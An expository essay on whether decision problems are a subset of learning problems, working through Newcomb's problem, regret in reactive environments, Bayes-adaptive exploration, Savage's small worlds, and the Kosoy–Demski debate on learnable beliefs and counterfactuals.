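# Decision Problems and Learning Problems: Does Learning Theory Contain Decision Theory When the Environment Reacts?

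## Decision problems, learning problems and environments that react

Decision theory is the study of what an agent should do, given what it believes and wants. Learning theory, as the term is used here, is the study of how well an agent can come to do when it starts out not knowing what its actions lead to. Most everyday choices don't require asking how the two subjects fit together, but the question is hard to avoid when the environment responds to the agent. The standard example is a puzzle about two boxes.

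### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a clear box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. It may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a reliable predictor guessed which the agent would do, and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if it guessed one-boxing. The agent knows all of this, and the contents of the opaque box are fixed before the agent chooses.

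| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one. Yet people who take one box nearly always get $1,000,000, while people who take both nearly always get $1,000. People in the debate all accept the rules of the puzzle but disagree about which probabilities belong in the calculation.

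An evidential decision theorist weights each outcome by the probability of the state of the world *given* the act:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) · u(A, S)

Here A is the act, S runs over the possible states (box full, box empty), and u(A, S) is the value of doing A when S holds. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time about both kinds of chooser, and count value in dollars. One-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. So the evidential theorist takes one box. With these prizes, one-boxing comes out ahead whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

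A causal decision theorist objects that the 0.99 measures how good a *sign* the act is, when the agent ought to care about what the act brings about. There are several ways to write this down. David Lewis's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets beside its rivals, is

U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(A, K)

Each K is a full hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does now, and the probability of K is the same for every act under consideration. Newcomb's problem needs only two hypotheses: the opaque box is full whatever the agent does, or empty whatever the agent does. Let p be the agent's probability that it is full. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of p. An agent who fully expects to two-box, and therefore sets p at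 0.01, compares $10,000 with $11,000 and takes both boxes.

Nozick remarked that people split almost evenly on the puzzle, with each half thinking the other silly. Professional philosophers were still divided in a 2020 survey, with 39.0% taking both boxes and 31.2% taking one, according to the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*. Causal theorists answer the objection that one-boxers end up rich by saying that the problem rewards irrationality. Some also accept, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor comes along, while maintaining that the act of one-boxing is irrational when the time comes. They therefore assess an act separately from a rule for acting, a distinction that matters a good deal once the environment can respond to the rule.

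This structure also arises without a science-fiction predictor, whenever an inferior act is correlated with a good state but does not cause it. For example, two people who think exactly alike might each have to decide in isolation whether to cooperate with the other. One person's cooperating is excellent evidence that the other cooperates, but it has no effect on whether the other does.

### The same boxes, a thousand times

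In the learning problem, an agent chooses between two buttons in each of a thousand rounds. Pressing the left button amounts to taking only the opaque box, and pressing the right amounts to taking both, but the agent is not told about the boxes, the predictor or its 99% accuracy. After each press, it sees only the sum of money it receives.

This agent has no probabilities to put into either formula, but it can press the buttons and average the payoffs from each. If the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever button the agent presses, the left button averages $990,000 and the right button $11,000, and ten presses of each are usually enough to show the difference. The agent therefore ends up one-boxing without any concept of causation or evidence.

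Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a learning-theoretic approach to AI alignment, raised this in the comments on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019). Kosoy argued that any reinforcement learner (a program that adjusts its behaviour to the rewards it receives) will come to one-box in the repeated problem because one-boxing gets it the money. Such an agent learns a model in which taking one box *causes* the money to be there. The claim is too broad, and whether it holds depends on exactly what the predictor responds to. For the two buttons as described, it holds for any learner that explores enough.

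Finding out is expensive, though, because each press of the right button gives up $979,000 on average. Ten exploratory presses cost $9.79 million out of the $990 million that a fully informed agent could expect. Learning theorists call this kind of shortfall regret and judge agents by it. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) surveys the simplest problems of this type, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines. One family of methods adds an allowance for uncertainty to each machine's average payout and plays the machine with the highest total. The allowance shrinks as the gambler tries that machine more often. When each machine's payouts follow a fixed distribution, the regret of such a method grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round approaches zero. As is typical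 in the field, this guarantee covers the total regret, and any single press may still be a bad one.

A *decision problem* is a choice among acts or policies for an agent that already has beliefs about the consequences. Newcomb's puzzle is an example when the predictor's 99% accuracy is given. A *learning problem* consists of a class of possible environments, a way of interacting with them and a standard of success for an agent that does not know which environment it is in. With the two buttons, the class might be all pairs of fixed payout distributions, and the standard might be that regret per round goes to zero. Demski's *Coherent Care* (2026) uses "decision problem" differently. It calls a set of beliefs plus a set of available actions a "decision-point", and reserves "decision problem" for a function that takes in an agent's whole decision procedure and returns a world. The function may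 call the procedure at several points.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every history of observations. "Press left unless the last press paid nothing" and "press left with probability 0.9, whatever happens" are both policies. The *horizon* is the number of rounds that count, which is a thousand for the buttons and one for Nozick's original problem. With a horizon of one, the agent never gets to use what it learns from its action.

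A *time discount* is a factor γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each round of delay, so the agent maximises the sum of γᵗ times the reward t rounds ahead. A dollar a hundred rounds away is worth about 37 cents now at γ = 0.99, while a dollar ten rounds away is worth about a tenth of a cent at γ = 0.5. Kosoy's notion of what an agent "converges" to concerns the limit as γ approaches 1. The reason given in the exchange under Finnveden's essay is that an agent starting in ignorance has no time to learn if it hardly cares about the future.

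### Four kinds of environment

The buttons paid out at fixed rates, which is about as easy as an environment gets. In this *random but fixed* kind of environment, chance decides what happens, and the chances are the same in every round whatever the agent has done. Weather is an everyday example, at least within a season, because carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain. A version of Newcomb's problem also belongs here, as Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) observe in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. If the predictor guesses the act with some fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomise in a way the predictor fails to foresee, an ordinary Markov decision process can model the problem. In this standard reinforcement learning model, rewards and the next state depend only on the present state and the action.

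An *oblivious* environment can follow any pattern, even a malicious one, as long as the whole pattern was fixed in advance. A pre-printed exam is oblivious because a student's answer to question three can't change question four, even if the examiner chose the questions out of spite. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi use the example of a rigged casino whose owner sets the payout of every machine in every round. The casino is oblivious if the owner sets the payouts without regard to how the gambler plays.

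If the owner watches the gambler and adjusts the machines, the casino is *reactive*, meaning its later behaviour depends on the gambler's past actions. Researchers in online learning call such an environment an adaptive adversary, though it need not be hostile. For example, a buyer who pays a haggling seller the first price asked on Monday will probably hear a higher price on Tuesday. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi point out that the difference between oblivious and reactive opponents only matters if the player randomises. An owner who knows a gambler's deterministic method can simulate the entire evening and write the worst possible schedule before the doors open.

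A *policy-dependent* environment responds to the agent's policy itself, not only to its actions. Bell and colleagues illustrate this with self-driving cars. Suppose an engineer tests a car that chooses at random each morning whether to drive carefully or aggressively, and other drivers don't know which it chose. Careful driving will probably look good, with fewer accidents and only slightly longer journeys. The company then deploys a fleet that always drives carefully. Other drivers read about the cars, or meet several of them, and start cutting them off. Journeys get much longer and some of the safety benefit disappears. The test measured the effects of careful *acts* among drivers who did not know the policy, but the fleet follows a careful policy that everyone knows. A haggling seller can react to a bid only after seeing it, whereas these drivers can exploit a careful car on its first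 trip.

The two boxes fit all four kinds of environment. Only the way the money gets into the opaque box has to change.

| Environment | What the reward in a round depends on | How the opaque box gets its money | Better choice to repeat for 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random but fixed | The present act, and chance | A predictor foresees the act with 99% accuracy | One box |
| Oblivious | The present act, and a schedule that predates round one | A host follows a list drawn up without regard to the agent | Both boxes |
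| Reactive | The present act and all earlier ones | A host fills the box if the agent took one box in the previous round | One box |
| Policy-dependent | The present act, and the probabilities in the policy | A host fills the box with the same probability that the policy gives to one-boxing | One box |

Suppose the reactive host leaves the box empty in the first round, and afterwards fills it exactly when the agent took one box the round before. Taking one box now costs the agent $1,000 and puts $1,000,000 in the next round's box, which the agent will collect whichever choice it makes then. If there is another round, taking one box is better whenever γ, the weight the agent gives to the next round, is above 0.001, because γ × $1,000,000 then exceeds $1,000.

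### External regret and realizability

*External regret* is the shortfall from the best fixed action, holding the environment's observed behaviour unchanged. Write rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) for the reward in round t after the actions a₁ to aₜ. Then over T rounds

external regret = maxₐ Σ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) − Σ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) gives the definition in terms of losses, and the formula here restates it in terms of rewards. In an oblivious environment, past actions don't affect rₜ, so the formula measures how much more the learner would have earned by repeating the best single action. A student who guessed "B" on every question of the pre-printed exam and scored 20, when "C" throughout would have scored 30, has an external regret of 10.

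External regret is a misleading measure of performance when the host reacts. An agent that takes one box in all thousand rounds finds the opaque box empty in the first round and full in the other 999, and earns $999 million. If it had taken both boxes every round and their contents had stayed the same, it would have earned $1,000 million, so its external regret is $1 million. An agent that always takes both boxes finds every opaque box empty and earns $1 million. With the same contents, no fixed action would have earned more, so its external regret is zero, even though it earned $998 million less than the first agent.

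The trouble with this comparison is that someone who had taken both boxes from the start would not have faced 999 full ones. For this reason, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call regret ambiguous against an opponent that adapts, and Arora and colleagues propose replacing it with *policy regret*, which takes into account how the environment would have responded to the alternative. External regret holds the contents of the boxes fixed while varying the act, exactly as the causal theorist does in the one-off problem. So although it looks like a neutral measure of success, it assumes a contested answer to Newcomb's problem.

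*Realizability* is the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. It holds for a gambler who is tossing a biased coin and considers every possible bias. Suppose instead that an agent faces the reactive host but considers only fixed payout rates for its two buttons. The agent starts by alternating, left then right, for twenty rounds. Every press of left follows a press of right, so the box is empty and the agent gets nothing. Every press of right follows a press of left, so the box is full and the agent gets $1,001,000. The agent concludes that right is the better button and presses it from then on, collecting $1,000 a round, although pressing left every time would soon bring in $1,000,000 a round. Occasionally trying left reinforces the mistake, because that press pays nothing and the press of right that follows pays $1,001,000. Pressing left twice in a row would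 expose the mistake, but the agent has no reason to try that under any of its hypotheses.

This is a simple example of a general concern. Bayesian learners start with a probability for each hypothesis and revise those probabilities as evidence arrives. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) note that the strongest guarantees for these learners rely on realizability, the assumption that one of the hypotheses is true. Without it, a learner can become confident in something false. They also think the assumption is implausible for an agent acting in the real world, because the world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complicated, and no hypothesis class that a computer could work with will include a complete description of the world.

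### The dispute

In the exchange under Finnveden's essay, Kosoy says that the usual approach to decision theory is confused, both in academic philosophy and among AI alignment researchers. People who take this approach assume that learning a model of the world can be separated from choosing given a model. Kosoy denies this and holds that a decision problem makes sense only as part of a learning problem.

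Abram Demski, who took the other part in that exchange, agrees that the two belong together. In *Coherent Care*, Demski still holds that the learning-theoretic versions of decision problems address more thoroughly how an agent gets into the situation described. The disagreement is over what the existing criteria for successful learning leave out. Demski points to choices an agent faces only once, conclusions it can reach by reasoning before it has any experience, and commitments it would benefit from making early.

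Many philosophers who work on Newcomb's problem accept neither position and continue to treat beliefs as given. Their ambition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is that decision theory should address every possible decision problem, realistic or not. On that view, it is reasonable to ask what an agent should do if it believes in a 99% accurate predictor, even if no agent could have learned that such a predictor exists.

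## What it could mean for one to contain the other

Someone who says that decision problems are a subset of learning problems may have any of four claims in mind:

- Encoding: every decision problem is a learning problem with only one hypothesis or only one round.
- Convergence: the right answer to a decision problem is whatever a good learner converges to when the problem repeats.
- Learnable beliefs: the beliefs that a decision theory uses must be of a kind that an agent could learn.
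- Fair tests: a problem whose set-up no agent could learn is not a fair test of rationality.

The encoding claim is trivially true. Any decision problem becomes a learning problem if the class contains a single environment, whose responses to each act have the probabilities the agent already assigns them, the interaction lasts one round, and success means getting the highest expected reward. The agent has nothing to find out, so the "learner" that succeeds is the one that picks the best act given its beliefs.

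This doesn't settle Newcomb's problem, because someone still has to specify the environment. Evidential theorists can specify one in which the chance that the opaque box is full depends on the act, and causal theorists can specify one in which it doesn't. In each case, a successful learner will choose the act those theorists recommend.

### Three claims that come apart

The other three claims are substantial, and accepting one of them does not commit anyone to the others.

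The reactive host rewards one-boxing a round late. If there is only one round, the box is certainly empty, so evidential and causal theorists would all take both boxes and get $1,000 instead of nothing. Over a thousand rounds, a good learner comes to take one box nearly every time. An agent could easily learn the host's rule, so the problem counts as a fair test with learnable beliefs, but the learner converges to the wrong answer for a single round.

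A defender of convergence can reply that a proper repetition must stop one round from affecting the next. That deals with the host, but the defender must still say which repetitions are proper and which learners are good. Bell and colleagues prove that value-based reinforcement learners, which estimate how much reward each action brings and choose accordingly, can converge only to a ratifiable policy, meaning one in which every action the agent chooses is optimal given that the agent follows that policy. If the policy that earns the most reward is not ratifiable, these learners will never settle on it. Defining good learners as those that reach the right answer would be circular.

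Convergence can also hold where the other two claims fail. In the two-button version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that sees only its payouts can't tell a 99% accurate predictor from a machine with no predictor that pays the same amounts equally often, so it could never learn that there is a predictor. If the predictor counts as part of the set-up, the problem is unfair, and a theory that relies on a belief in the predictor relies on something unlearnable. The learner still converges to the left button. Under a more lenient version of the fair-tests claim, the agent would only need to be able to learn how its rewards depend on its actions, and establishing which predictor problems qualify would then take some mathematics.

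Learnable beliefs and fair tests are easier to confuse. The first is about the form of a belief, and the second is about a particular problem. Suppose the only agent in the world faces the only lever of its kind, which pays a fortune with probability 0.7 and kills the agent with probability 0.3. The probability of an outcome given an act is an ordinary kind of thing to learn, but this agent can't learn this one, because a single pull tells it very little and it may not survive to make another. Someone could insist on learnable beliefs and still think it fair to ask what the agent should do if it is told the odds. Someone could also test theories only on problems that agents could have learned about, yet accept a theory that relies on hidden causes no data could reveal.

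Kosoy uses more than one of these claims in the exchange under Finnveden's essay. Kosoy appeals to convergence in observing that reinforcement learners come to one-box, and supports learnable beliefs by arguing that realistic agents have to learn whatever they know. Since the claims are independent, the one-boxing learners are not evidence that beliefs must be learnable.

### Learning as a kind of deciding

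Statisticians established the opposite inclusion long before this dispute. Part of the impetus came from the US Navy, as Giocoli recounts in *From Wald to Savage* (2011). In early 1943 Captain Garret Schuyler complained that statisticians wanted far too many shells fired before they would compare two methods of firing them. He said an experienced ordnance officer could often see which method was better after a few hundred rounds. That April the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that could stop early. At each stage the tester chooses whether to accept the hypothesis, reject it or make another observation, so the choice to gather more evidence is part of the decision problem.

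Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, built a general theory along these lines. The statistician knows only that the true probability distribution F belongs to a class Ω. A *decision function* δ is a complete rule for what to observe first, what to observe next given the results so far, when to stop, and what to conclude. Wald defines its *risk* r(F, δ) as the expected loss from a wrong conclusion plus the expected cost of the observations when F is the true distribution. If losses and observation costs count as negative rewards, the rule's expected reward is −r(F, δ). Wald proposes to judge a rule by its risk function alone.

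One of Wald's examples compares two ways of learning from nine measurements whether an unknown mean θ is below zero. The measurements vary around θ with a standard deviation of 1. One rule uses their average and the other their median. If θ is 0.5, the average gives the wrong answer 6.7% of the time and the median 11.0%. The average is never worse and sometimes better, which in Wald's terms makes it "uniformly better". A statistician can also take four measurements first, and the other five only if the average of the four is close to zero. This saves measurements with almost no loss of accuracy.

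A method of learning is therefore one of the options in a decision problem. In most problems no single method is best for every F, so the statistician needs a way to choose among methods. Given a prior, which assigns a probability to each F before any observation, the *Bayes solution* is the method with the highest expected reward averaged over the prior. When there is no prior, Wald considers it reasonable to choose the method with the lowest worst-case risk, which in terms of rewards is maximin.

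Under weak conditions, Wald (1947) showed in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, for any decision rule that is not a Bayes solution, some Bayes solution does at least as well whatever the truth is. A statistician who rejects priors would thus lose nothing by acting as if they had one. The theorem does not specify which prior to use, and Giocoli stresses that Wald used priors as a mathematical tool without endorsing the Bayesian view of probability.

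Wald's inclusion also depends on the class Ω, which Wald treats as given and assumes to contain the true distribution F. The statistician chooses what to measure, but measuring does not change F, so the theory starts from an environment that doesn't react.

### Exploration as one large decision

A prior can do the same job when actions do change the environment. An agent in a Markov decision process may not know the payouts or how its actions move it from state to state, but it can treat its beliefs about them as part of the state. Each action then leads from one combination of situation and belief to another, with probabilities that the agent can compute from its prior. This enlarged process is called a *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*, which *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) traces to work by Duff in 2002. Learning as well as possible, given the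 prior, is equivalent to choosing the best actions in the enlarged process.

The smallest interesting example has two slot machines and two plays. Machine A always pays $0.50. Machine B pays $1 with an unknown probability μ and otherwise nothing. The agent's prior for μ is uniform between 0 and 1, so B's first play pays $0.50 on average, the same as A's.

Suppose the agent plays B first. Under the uniform prior, B pays on its first play with probability 1/2 and on both of two plays with probability 1/3 (the average of μ²). After one payment, the probability of another is therefore (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3, and the agent should play B again. By symmetry, after a failure the probability of a payment is 1/3, and the agent should switch to A. In dollars, the expected total is

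1/2 + (1/2 × 2/3) + (1/2 × 1/2) = 13/12

If the agent plays A first, it learns nothing about B, and its two plays are worth $1 in total. Exploring by playing B first is worth 1/12 of a dollar more, or about 8 cents. The agent should even give up some money to explore. If A pays a known amount k slightly above $0.50, playing B first is worth 5/6 + k/2 and playing A twice is worth 2k, so exploring is better as long as k is below 5/9, or about $0.56.

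The agent in this example learns, but it never needs a separate principle telling it to explore. It compares the expected rewards of complete policies, such as "play B, then stay if it paid and switch if it didn't". If h stands for a hypothesis about the environment and π for a policy, then

V(π) = Σ P(h) · E[total reward | h, π]

A learning problem plus a prior is a decision problem, because the prior P(h) gives every policy a definite expected reward, which is all a decision problem requires.

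The prior also determines how much learning is worth. The table varies only the prior for B. In every row, A pays $0.50 and B's first play is worth $0.50.

| Prior for B's probability of paying | Probability of a second payment after one payment | Expected total if B comes first | Value of exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 1/2 | 1/2 | $1.00 | $0.00 |
| Concentrated around 1/2 (the distribution Beta(2,2)) | 3/5 | $1.05 | $0.05 |
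| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 2/3 | $1.08 | $0.08 |
| Either 0 or 1, equally likely | 1 | $1.25 | $0.25 |

Four agents who agree about the next play can thus disagree about whether trying B is worth 10 cents, and each is right given its own prior. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) makes the same qualification when it describes the Bayes-adaptive agent as acting optimally "according to its prior belief".

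Some learning theorists do without a prior. Nowak, in *Statistical Decision and Learning Theory*, contrasts a decision theorist, who knows the relevant probabilities and computes the best rule, with a learner who has only n examples and picks the rule that did best on them. Suppose there are N candidate rules and each prediction costs between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − q, the expected reward of the learner's choice then falls short of the best candidate's by no more than

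2 √((ln N + ln(2/q)) / 2n)

For 1,000 candidates and 10,000 examples, the shortfall is at most 0.046 with 95% probability. This formula has no prior, but someone has to choose the candidates, and if they are all bad, the learner can only be expected to do nearly as well as the best of them. The proof also assumes that the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution.

Each subject can formally contain the other, because a decision problem is a learning problem with one hypothesis, and adding a prior to a learning problem makes it a decision problem. The actual disagreement between the two sides is over where the prior and the class of hypotheses come from, which neither construction specifies.

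### Small worlds

L. J. Savage, whose axioms are a standard justification for maximising expected utility with subjective probabilities, saw that the theory needed a starting point it could not supply. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published 1954) treats a chain of decisions as a single choice of policy, much as the Bayes-adaptive agent does. Savage summed up this approach as "Look before you leap". Taken to its limit, it would require a person to survey every possible policy for the rest of their life and choose one now. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous", because nobody could do it even for a picnic or a game of chess. Bayes-adaptive planners face the same problem, since the number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of steps they plan ahead.

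Savage's remedy was to apply the theory to a *small world*, which leaves out most distinctions between possible states so that a person really can consider every state before choosing. Jones, for example, is choosing between a sedan, a convertible and keeping $1,000. A small-world analysis treats each option as a definite prize, although each is a gamble in the larger world. The value of the convertible, for instance, depends on whether Jones gets a long vacation somewhere warm.

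Savage showed that a small world can satisfy all the axioms and still give the wrong probabilities. Suppose Jones thinks a sunny summer and a rainy one are equally likely, but values owning a convertible three times as much in a sunny summer as in a rainy one. Jones will prefer a ticket that wins the convertible in a sunny summer to one that wins it in a rainy summer. An analyst who assumes that the car has a fixed value will conclude that Jones assigns sunshine a probability of 3/4. Savage thought such errors were unlikely, but admitted to having no practical test for them and no general rule for selecting small worlds, which Savage thought may be a matter of judgment and experience.

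The economist Ken Binmore has defended the restriction at length. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) argues that Savage's axioms require only that a person's decisions be consistent with one another, which doesn't make the beliefs behind them accurate. *Rationality of Belief* gives the example of a graduate student who is certain of being among the best economists in the world. The student can satisfy every axiom and still remain certain after any number of rejections, because Bayes' rule never lowers a probability of 1.

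Binmore also has an account of where a sensible prior comes from. A person imagines each course events might take and asks what their gut feeling would be after seeing it. These judgments will probably conflict, so the person adjusts them until they are consistent. A single prior then reproduces all of them through Bayes' rule, which becomes mere bookkeeping. In a small world, the person has therefore done the difficult part of learning before applying decision theory.

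In a large world Alice can't finish this exercise. Binmore gives the financial crisis of 2007–2008 as an example of an event that many people had not properly considered. Under Bayes' rule, if two possibilities both fall within an event, learning that the event has happened can never change which of them is more likely. Binmore thinks it can be rational for Alice to reverse that ranking when the event makes her think through implications she had never examined.

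Binmore reads Savage as calling it ridiculous to apply his theory outside a small world, but Savage's own claim was somewhat weaker. He ridiculed the idea of planning a whole life in advance, and held that using the larger of two worlds does no harm in principle. A committed Bayesian could therefore attribute the difficulty with large worlds to human limitations rather than to a flaw in the theory. The argument about accuracy is harder to answer, because even unlimited computing power would not make a consistent prior a good one.

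None of this gives learning theory an advantage. Binmore points out that the theorems Bayesians use to show that beliefs approach the truth assume a finite set of states, each with a positive prior probability. Wald's class Ω and Nowak's list of candidates are small worlds too. The restriction to small worlds also does not rule out Newcomb's problem. Binmore counts a game as a small world almost by definition, and it is as reasonable to count a puzzle whose acts, prizes and predictor's accuracy are specified. But the restriction does not explain how an agent could come to hold the beliefs assumed in the puzzle. Savage left that to judgment and experience, whereas Kosoy's requirement that beliefs be learnable would rule out any small world whose beliefs are of a kind that experience could not have produced.

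## The argument that beliefs must be learnable

Kosoy argued for this requirement in 2019, in online discussions with other AI alignment researchers. The argument has four steps:

1. Every decision theory assumes that an agent's beliefs take a particular form.
2. Realistic agents have to learn what they believe.
3. A form of belief means something only if it comes with a way of learning beliefs of that form.
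4. So a theory of choice cannot be separated from a theory of learning.

### The form of a belief

Kosoy uses "the form of a belief" to mean its type signature, a programming term for the kind of thing it is, as opposed to its content. For a causal decision theorist, a belief is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. For an evidential decision theorist, it is a joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of act and outcome. In updateless decision theory, the agent should follow the policy that looked best before it had any evidence, and a belief might be something like a computer program in which the agent looks for copies of itself.

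Philosophers had already asked part of this question. *Decision Theory, Intelligent Planning and Counterfactuals* (2009) considers what an agent must know about causes for its choices to count as rational, and distinguishes this from the narrower problem behind Newcomb's puzzle. Kosoy also requires that the agent be able to learn what it must know.

The thousand rounds with two buttons show why the form matters. An agent that records each press and payout can estimate their joint distribution from its notes. The notes don't determine a causal diagram, because at least two diagrams fit them. In one, pressing left puts the money in the box. In another, something in the agent's character makes it press left and also leads the predictor to fill the box. A causal decision theorist would press left given the first diagram and right given the second.

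The agent can test this by tossing a coin to choose the button. If the predictor can't foresee the toss and fills the box half the time, the left button averages $500,000 and the right $501,000, so pressing left was not producing the money. If the predictor foresees the toss too, the averages stay at $990,000 and $11,000. The experiment then gives exactly the results the agent would see if pressing left did produce the money. The "causation" a learner finds can therefore differ from physical causation. The learner's causal arrows summarise what follows its own actions, and a physicist who could watch the predictor at work would draw them differently.

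Kosoy is not entirely consistent about how closely a form of belief must be tied to learning. In the thread under Finnveden's essay, Kosoy says a form of belief is meaningful only if it comes with an algorithm for learning beliefs of that form. Elsewhere, Kosoy accepts that parts of an agent's beliefs may come from its prior and be impossible to learn, and requires only that the form be compatible with learning. This weaker requirement is easier to defend but implies less. Learning theorists can use it to rule out some forms of belief, but decision theorists can still work independently with any form that meets it.

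*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a later statement of Kosoy's programme, defines having learned a fact as behaving optimally given that fact. An agent can learn which of several hypotheses is true if, whichever one is true, it ends up behaving as well as if it had known. It therefore doesn't have to distinguish hypotheses under which the same behaviour is optimal, such as a predictor behind the two buttons and a machine that pays the same amounts.

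An obvious objection to the claim that agents must learn what they believe is that someone could simply tell them. Nozick's readers know about the predictor because the puzzle describes it. But an agent that is told something still has to learn whom to believe. Demski raised a related case in the thread, in which a predictor is likely to be right on the first round. Kosoy asked how the agent would know that. If it had met many predictors one after another, it would have learned a model in which one-boxing causes the predictor to cooperate. Demski suggested that an agent could reach the belief by reasoning about similar cases. This is harder to answer than the objection about being told, and it matters most for decisions an agent faces only once.

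### Descriptions from the outside

Another reason Kosoy starts with the learner is that decision problems often describe the agent from a third party's point of view. The narrator of Newcomb's puzzle can see both the agent and the predictor, and can state that the prediction matches the act. It is much less clear how the agent itself should express this.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy explained that the standard hypotheses in reinforcement learning specify what the agent will observe after each sequence of actions and observations, and "It will predict what I do" is not such a hypothesis. Kosoy therefore asks what model an agent in this situation would learn, instead of beginning with a causal diagram as decision theorists usually do. The more general question is what beliefs Alice should expect Bob to learn, given her own beliefs about a world that contains him.

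Kosoy proposes translating Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor into a hypothesis under which the prediction could be anything, but a false prediction would lead to an infinitely good outcome. The agent will never see a false prediction, so nothing it observes can contradict this hypothesis. It judges each act by its worst case. If it takes one box, either the predictor expected that and the agent gets $1,000,000, or the prediction was false and the outcome is infinitely good, so the worst case is $1,000,000. By the same reasoning, the worst case for taking both boxes is $1,000. The agent therefore takes one box, even though its hypothesis doesn't include the claim that the predictor responds to its choice.

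Kosoy at first regarded the infinite reward as ad hoc, but later reinterpreted it as a way of expressing that a false prediction is impossible. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* develops the mathematics further. The translation succeeds only for some predictor problems.

### Counterfactuals as a starting point

A counterfactual here is a claim about what would happen if the agent took some action, even one it won't take. Causal and evidential theorists disagree about how to work these out, and Kosoy thinks the difficulty in decision theory comes mainly from trying to prescribe a meaning for them. Kosoy proposes treating them as basic from the agent's point of view. A chess player doesn't need a theory of what it means to move the bishop instead of the knight, because the rules already give the position that follows each legal move. Likewise, each of the agent's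 hypotheses already specifies what follows each action. In a sense, the agent believes it has free will, and the interesting question is which counterfactuals result when someone translates an outside description into the agent's terms.

In this respect, Kosoy says, reinforcement learning resembles causal decision theory. The learner's model has links from past actions and observations to the next observation, but no links into the actions, which the agent sets however it likes. The comparison puzzled Finnveden, since learners that don't build a model of the world seem to end up with the evidential theorist's policy in most or all cases. The two remarks are compatible because the model can have the structure of a causal theory while its numbers come from correlations that a causal theorist would refuse to use.

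Other researchers think the agent's apparent freedom is what needs explaining. *Embedded Agency* (2019) starts by observing that an agent inside the physical world is not given its environment as a function from actions to outcomes. It has to reason about itself as a physical thing whose parts could be modified. Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, similarly models an agent who sees herself both as a decision-maker and as part of nature. If physical processes determine what such an agent will do, we can ask what "if it had done otherwise" refers to, and Kosoy's proposal gives no answer from the agent's own point of view.

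Kosoy has since acknowledged a drawback of this approach, which *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls "Cartesian privilege". Agents whose hypotheses are all about their own actions and observations in effect believe that they occupy a special place in the universe. Scientists look for simple equations governing particles or fields. Equations for the colour at each point of someone's retina would be very complicated, so an agent that prefers simple hypotheses about its observations is not applying Occam's razor as a scientist would. Kosoy has worked on a framework without this privilege, but it constrains what agents can value in a way Kosoy calls bizarre. The 2019 proposal is therefore better read as a starting point than as a finished account of counterfactuals.

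Demski later gave up looking for a single correct procedure too. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* suggests that a very broad range of counterfactual beliefs can be valid for the agent that holds them, if they meet a few coherence constraints. Similarly, probability theory requires the probabilities of rain and no rain to add up to 1 but doesn't fix either. Kosoy expects learning to provide more than coherence alone can. Binmore's graduate student had perfectly consistent but false beliefs about being a great economist, and an agent could have equally consistent but false beliefs about what each button would do.

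### Can the separation be a useful approximation?

Chris Leong, another commenter on Finnveden's essay, objected to the step from learnable beliefs to a single theory, arguing that people can use a model that separates learning from choice without assuming that the two really are separate. Calculus, for instance, treats space as infinitely divisible, but people can use it to find the volume of a sphere without believing that space really is. The model only has to work as an approximation. Kosoy did not reply to this in the thread.

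For ordinary decisions, Leong seems to be right. An atom is about a hundred-millionth of a centimetre across, so someone who treats a ball of radius 1 cm as continuous gets its volume wrong by about three parts in a hundred million. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can use the forecaster's probability of rain without asking how the forecaster arrived at it. A Bayes-adaptive agent can separate learning from deciding exactly, with no loss. Given its prior, it can update its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then choose the best policy in light of them.

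In Newcomb's problem, however, representing beliefs as a joint distribution rather than a causal diagram can reverse the decision, with nearly a million dollars at stake. Unlike someone using calculus, a decision theorist who assumes one form of belief doesn't know how large the resulting error might be. Leong's objection therefore shows that the separation is not always a mistake, but it gives little reason to think the separation is safe in the puzzles that decision theorists disagree on.

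### Caring about what one never sees

Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, raised a different problem in a discussion with Demski. In a typical learning problem, the agent sees its reward immediately, but in decision theory its utility may depend on parts of the universe it can't see. It gets no feedback about those parts, so the usual results from learning theory seem hard to apply.

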